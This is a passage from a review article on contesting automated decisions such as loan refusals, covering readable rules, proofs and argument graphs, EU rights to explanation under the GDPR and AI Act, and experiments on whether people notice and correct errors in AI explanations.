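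The proof also assumes that the lender has the new evidence about everyone, but applicants will mostly submit evidence that helps them. The lender's model can't process this evidence, and Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the two sides will often have to negotiate over how much it should count.

### What rules, proofs and argument graphs would reveal

Systems with a readable part help most when an input is wrong.

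| Evidence | Rule set | Proof | Argument graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good models disagree | Only if developers learn several rule sets | Only if several translations of the policy exist | Only if the system writes several graphs |
| An input is wrong | Yes, if the recorded facts appear with the rules | Yes, the facts are among the premises | Yes, if the graph shows the facts behind each argument |
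| The system overlooked evidence | Shows which facts the rules use, so people can see what is missing | Shows a missing fact only if the policy mentions it | Does not reveal it, but people can add it as an argument |

An applicant who sees only the rules used to refuse them cannot tell whether an equally accurate set would have decided differently. CLIPPER and boosted stumps, for example, could be equally accurate on average and still disagree about individual people. If an organisation keeps several versions of its rules in logic, it can use a solver to compare them.

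Overlooked evidence affects proofs and argument graphs differently. In standard logic, adding a premise never invalidates a proof. Suppose a passenger misses a flight because of a death in the family, and the refund policy has no exception for bereavement. The proof that they are ineligible remains valid whatever documents they send, so they would have to get the policy changed. In an argument graph, the death can be added as an argument for the refund, which may reverse the decision. But someone has to decide how strong that argument is and whether the airline's policy allows it.

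### Contesting as a dialogue about norms

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal dialogue about whether the organisation's policy and the law permitted the decision. The paper distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A lender that says it took an applicant's age into account has explained a refusal, but has not shown that the refusal was lawful. To justify it, the lender might cite a policy that borrowers must finish repaying before they retire.

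In the dialogue, a representative of the organisation and the person affected take turns giving arguments. In the youth loan example, the representative could begin by asserting that the application should fail. The applicant denies this, so the representative must give a reason, namely that the applicant is over 18. The applicant replies that unemployed people under 25 can also apply, which defeats the representative's reason if the policy makes this an exception to the age limit. The representative then produces an identity card showing that the applicant is 26.

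Bare assertions are the weakest arguments, and arguments based on the facts given to the system are the strongest, although the applicant could still prove that the recorded age is wrong. The dialogue ends when one side has no strong enough reply. If that side is the representative, the appeal succeeds, and the organisation may then have to take some action, such as reconsidering the loan.

This approach allows more kinds of objection than the three that Freiesleben and colleagues discuss. An applicant can argue that the lender applied the wrong rule, counted adult children as dependants, approved somebody else in the same circumstances or acted unfairly. None of these objections requires access to the inside of the model, which Dignum and colleagues treat as a black box. The successful lawsuit over DOGE's grant terminations didn't require such access either.

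The dialogue needs norms that both sides can read and an agreed way to rank arguments. Dignum and colleagues expect the institution to define which kinds of argument and evidence it accepts, at least if a computer is to arbitrate. A lender could use that power to exclude arguments about fairness. Dignum and colleagues say that people should be able to contest those rules too, but leave open who would settle that dispute. Their paper proposes research and reports no trial with people.

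### What European law requires

European Union law gives people some of these rights through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, and the AI Act.

| Provision | Decisions covered | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Any use of their personal data, with additional rights for automated decisions under Article 22 | Access to their data and, for those decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved" |
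| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to give their view and a chance to contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with such effects that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

Article 22 generally prohibits fully automated decisions of this kind, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The rights in the table apply to decisions based on a contract or consent. A law that authorises such decisions must provide its own safeguards.

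The main ruling on what an explanation must contain is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, and argued that trade secrets entitled it to withhold the rest.

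The Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had thought that she should receive the formula and the value it assigned to each of her details, but the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. For a credit profile, telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be sufficient. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

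An explanation has to be both faithful and easy to understand. An LLM's plausible reasoning text would not be faithful if it described principles that the system did not apply. A complete log of a program's steps would be faithful but probably too long to understand easily. A short rule shown with the recorded facts could meet both requirements. The GDPR doesn't require the model itself to be readable, so a lender may use a complex one, but it must still explain the decision.

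The Court of Justice held that explanations are mainly meant to let people contest decisions effectively, yet it suggested a form of explanation that, according to Freiesleben and colleagues, often can't prove a decision wrong. They think the GDPR arguably also entitles people to learn whether equally good models disagree and to test altered inputs, but the judgment doesn't order either. Challenges based on incorrect inputs have clearer legal support, because Article 15 lets people see their data and check it for errors. People can also submit overlooked evidence when they give their view under Article 22, but the article doesn't guarantee that it will change the decision.

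Article 86 of the AI Act has no practical effect yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, together with the rules that define high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that matter here, such as employment, education and access to essential services. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the postponement took effect in late July.

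The postponement doesn't include Article 86, so the article has formally applied since August. But according to a Council of the EU working paper, written while the change was still a proposal, no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies. People therefore can't use the right before December 2027. Even then, systems already in use will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

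Like the GDPR, Article 86 does not require a readable model. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. But Article 86 itself gives people only a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a person makes with the help of an AI system, whereas the right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated ones. The Court of Justice has interpreted "decision" broadly for credit scores, so some applicants will have both rights. Others may receive an explanation from a loan officer but have to look elsewhere in the law for a right to challenge the decision.

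## Studies of whether people understand and correct such decisions

An applicant can use an explanation to contest a decision only if they understand it and notice what is wrong. The successful corrections described so far provide little evidence about whether applicants can do this. In ArgEval's correction exercise, for example, the system's builders made the edits, and they already knew the right treatments. Finding out what other people can do requires experiments in which they use the explanations.

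### What experiments can measure

One test of understanding is simulation, in which people read an explanation and predict what the system will decide. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses two further tasks. In verification, people check whether a given answer is consistent with the explanation. In a counterfactual task, they work out whether changing one detail of the case would change the result. If a lender refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income, a counterfactual question might be whether paying off a car loan would get an applicant at 43% approved. People planning an appeal or a new application often need to answer such questions.

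People can understand a system and still rely on it at the wrong times. *Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures over-trust, the share of an AI system's wrong answers that people follow, and under-trust, the share of its right answers that they reject. If a system is right in 10 of 15 cases, someone who accepts every answer will be right 67% of the time without reading any explanation, but their over-trust will be 100%. Rejecting every answer eliminates over-trust but raises under-trust to 100%. A useful explanation lowers one of these rates without raising the other by as much. Correction needs a separate measure because people can notice that an answer is wrong and replace it with another wrong answer.

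Researchers also ask people how clear, useful or satisfying they found an explanation. These ratings are easy to collect but a poor guide to performance. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) describes an experiment in which 80 people checked an LLM's solutions to school maths problems. Some saw ordinary reasoning text, and others saw self-contained steps with links between them. Each person checked four solutions, two of which were wrong, and could tell the LLM what to fix.

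| | Structured steps | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 7 | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Ease of use, out of 7 | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions put right, among people who noticed a mistake | 36% | 60% |

The structured steps got significantly higher ratings, but people who used them did not differ significantly from those given ordinary text in how well they judged or corrected the solutions. The last row covers only 13 people with structured steps and 24 with ordinary text, because the other 43 never correctly recognised a mistake. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefits of the structure, since the structured solutions were about three times as long.

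### Showing people how a model works

The largest experiments on this question predate today's LLMs. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, recruited 3,800 people for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula. The simpler of two versions used only two features:

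price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

The other version used eight features. All participants saw the same details of each apartment and, with one exception, the same prediction, so differences in their estimates came from how the experimenters presented the model.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were clearly better at simulating the model. They also reported more confidence in it than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. But they did not follow its predictions more closely. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better, on average, to accept the predictions than to adjust them. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

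The experimenters also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this bad prediction than people who could not, even though seeing the formula might be expected to help them spot the problem. The experimenters investigated why in the later experiments.

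| Experiment | People | What changed | Correction of the large error by people who saw the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people read a warning that the layout was unusual | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

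Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout, and the effect of the warning supports this. Another possible cause is that people in the first two experiments had just guessed what the model would predict. Those who could see the formula guessed high and may have stuck to that figure. However, the fourth experiment left out the guessing step and the formula still made people worse at correcting the error, so the earlier guesses cannot be the whole explanation.

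The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction after seeing it:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Weight of advice measures how far people move from their first estimate toward a prediction. Somebody who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway, so their weight of advice is 0.5. This measure did not differ significantly between the two-feature model shown with its formula and the eight-feature model shown without its formula. Labelling the predictions as a human expert's made no significant difference either.

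These results concern ordinary people and one kind of formula, and people might respond differently to a set of rules or arguments. But the formula was shorter than most of the scorecards and rule sets described earlier, and its flaw was visible. So a faithful and readable explanation doesn't ensure that people will notice a serious error, and it may sometimes make them less likely to notice it.

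### How the length and form of rules affect readers

Lage and colleagues wrote sets of rules by hand about which foods or medicines would suit imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed the results of the 367 who passed a practice test and did not stop for long periods. In different experiments, they varied the length of the rules, the number of new concepts and how often the same condition appeared. A new concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in several rules. They either named and defined it at the top or wrote it out in full each time.

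| Change | Extra time per question, medicines | Extra time per question, foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more concept | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| Naming concepts instead of writing them out | 13.0 seconds | 7.9 seconds |

Concepts had significant effects for both subjects, but extra lines had a significant effect for only one. Repeating a condition had no significant effect on time. Surprisingly, names slowed people down, even though programmers use them to make code shorter and clearer. Readers may have lost time looking up the definitions.

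None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Complexity could still cause errors in practice, because the participants had been told to put accuracy before speed and had already passed a test. A hurried loan officer might give up early instead of taking longer. Participants were less accurate on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions, so rules that let people predict a decision may be less helpful for working out how to change it.

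Kumar and colleagues use the number of rules as a sign that CLIPPER's output is readable. By the estimates above, going from 4.5 rules to 13.5, the range of CLIPPER's medians, would add about ten seconds to a reader's time. The true increase is probably larger, because readers of the aliens' rules had to find the line that applied, whereas readers of a CLIPPER decision must add up the weights of every rule that applies. The number of rules also doesn't reflect the concepts inside them. A translated policy with many intermediate variables could be slow to read even if every rule were short.

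The arrangement of the rules also affects how well people understand them. Lage and colleagues cite two studies that show this. In a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from separate rules than from an ordered list. In a 2011 study of credit scoring by Huysmans and colleagues, people were more accurate with decision tables than with other forms. An organisation could therefore make the same logic easier to use by changing only its layout.

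### Graphs and programs compared with ordinary text

Two recent experiments compared an LLM's reasoning presented as ordinary text with the same reasoning in a more structured form. In Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, 125 university students each checked ten solutions to school maths problems. One group saw ordinary text. The other three groups saw, respectively, text in coloured steps, lines resembling a computer program, and a graph that linked each number to the numbers used to calculate it.

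| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Wrong step identified | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three structured formats led to higher accuracy than ordinary text on both measures. Accuracy in judging solutions did not differ significantly among the three, so the experiment doesn't show that a graph or a program is better than well-presented text. The structured formats shared several features that the ordinary text lacked, including a summary of the problem and a consistent colour for each quantity. These features may account for much of the improvement.

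The experiment is also a weak test of appropriate reliance, because nine of the ten solutions contained errors. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than the average for any format. Identifying the wrong step is a better measure, because students can't do that just by rejecting every solution. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, presumably because of a copying mistake, but the separate comparisons with ordinary text support the main result.

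Schröppel used problems from the same collection and found no such improvement. His structured solutions were much longer than the ordinary ones, whereas Zhou and colleagues changed only how the reasoning was presented. Schröppel's participants also saw as many right solutions as wrong ones, and the errors were ones the LLM had made, not ones researchers had planted. Those conditions are closer to real use, but his experiment was smaller and each person checked only four solutions.

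Of these experiments, *Graphionale* comes closest to testing argument graphs. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 map the arguments for and against an answer to a puzzle. They showed 204 people either the map or a text with the same content, organised under headings and bullet points. Some people solved word puzzles, such as putting seven objects in order, and others completed patterns of shapes. Each person answered 15 questions and could change each answer after seeing the LLM's reasoning. On five of the questions, the LLM had argued for a wrong answer.

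| Effect of the graph compared with text | Word puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | 14.4 points lower | No significant difference |
| Under-trust | No significant difference | 18.6 points higher |
| Errors corrected | 12.7 points higher | 23.3 points lower |
| Satisfaction rating | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |

For word puzzles, the benefit came from the hard questions, where the graph raised the share of errors that people corrected by 18.2 percentage points. Each person saw four hard questions with wrong reasoning, so the graph helped them correct about 0.7 more errors on average. The overall share of good decisions on hard questions rose by 5.7 points, which was not quite statistically significant. An exploratory analysis suggested that the benefit was concentrated among people who said they enjoy effortful thinking.

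People liked the graph less than the text for the kind of puzzle where it helped them, and more for the kind where it made their decisions worse. An organisation that chose its explanations by customer feedback would therefore have chosen the worse format both times. With visual puzzles, people also spent less time on each question with the graph than with the text (28.2 seconds compared with 36.7), possibly because the graph gave them a false sense that they had understood.

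Wang and colleagues explain the reversal by a mismatch between an abstract graph and a task that requires looking at pictures. The errors they found in a sample of the LLM's arguments for wrong answers suggest a more specific reason. Arguments about the word puzzles mostly contained bad inferences from true statements, while those about the visual puzzles more often contained false statements about the picture. A graph shows which statement is meant to follow from which, so it can expose a bad inference, but it doesn't help people check whether the LLM described a shape's position correctly. If this is right, an argument graph may help a loan applicant see that a refusal doesn't follow from the stated facts, but not that the system misread their income. To see that, they need to compare the recorded facts with the original document.

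### Systems without a test on users

*Graphionale*'s graphs have no scores or formula, and people could not edit them. Systems with these features have been tested less with people. Dejl and colleagues leave user studies of ArgEval to future work, as Freedman and colleagues do for ArgLLMs. The paper on ArgLLM-App reports no test of whether people use its editing tools well. The app limits graphs to two layers on the reasonable guess that more would overload users. The experiments described here also didn't test decision rules written by an LLM or proofs from a solver.

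Without such tests, nobody can conclude that people find more errors with a scored graph than with an LLM's ordinary reasoning. A graph may expose a bad inference without exposing a bad score. It is also unclear whether people can predict what their edits will do. In the glioblastoma example, few doctors would expect that removing the strongest argument for a treatment barely changes the treatment's strength. Experimenters could test this by asking people to predict the result of each edit before making it.

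The evidence also does not show that people and a contestable system together make better decisions than the system alone. In the apartment experiments, people's adjustments usually made the estimates worse. Vasileiou and colleagues, who argue for such systems, list whether people improve on the system's decisions as an open question, and also ask whether inspecting and correcting arguments takes longer than doing the work without the system. Even if a system guaranteed that every edit had the right effect, people using it could decide no better than the system alone and take longer than they would without it.

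*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes a procedure that researchers could adapt. Participants judge a claim and state their confidence, then either discuss it with one LLM for three rounds or watch two LLMs argue for opposite sides. Afterwards they judge the claim again and explain their decision. Replacing the debate with an editable argument graph would show whether the graph makes people's judgements more accurate or only makes people more confident.

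Such a test should also include people with something at stake. The participants in the experiments above were helping to solve a problem, whereas a refused applicant wants a particular answer. The applicant will probably search harder for errors, so over-trust may matter less, but they may also object to correct arguments. Results from puzzles and house prices don't show which effect would be larger.

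### Whether experts benefit when other people do not

A defender of readable systems can reply that lay users are the wrong people to test. Few citizens read a tax code, but everybody benefits when the lawyers and auditors who do read it find a fault. On this view, a readable record is worth keeping even if most applicants never look at it.

The apartment experiments offer some support for this. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from their formula that it would overvalue bathrooms. They note that this would have been harder with an opaque model. The formula therefore helped experts predict where an error would occur, although it distracted participants from that error. The experts had time to study the formula and were looking for faults, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

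Experts also improved a system by reading it in ArgEval's correction exercise and during the hours of work on Ryanair's refund rules. But in all these cases the experts had built the system or the test. An outside auditor would know less, and might do just as well by running test cases through an opaque model as by reading the rules. Arcuschin and colleagues ran such cases and found that religion influenced loan decisions. A fair test would give some auditors the rules and let others only run cases, plant the same faults for both groups, and count how many each group found.

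Even if the auditors with the rules did better, that would support a narrower claim than designers of contestable systems usually make. An auditor who reads the shared rules can find a bad threshold or a missing exception, but will not normally see that the system misread one applicant's payslip, so the applicant still has to notice that error.

To make this easier, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose that people make their own estimate before they see the model's, and that the system warn them about unusual cases and hide its internal details until they ask for them. Of these, they tested only the warning on its own. A lender could similarly show applicants the facts it recorded and ask them to correct any mistakes before showing them the rules or arguments that led to the refusal.
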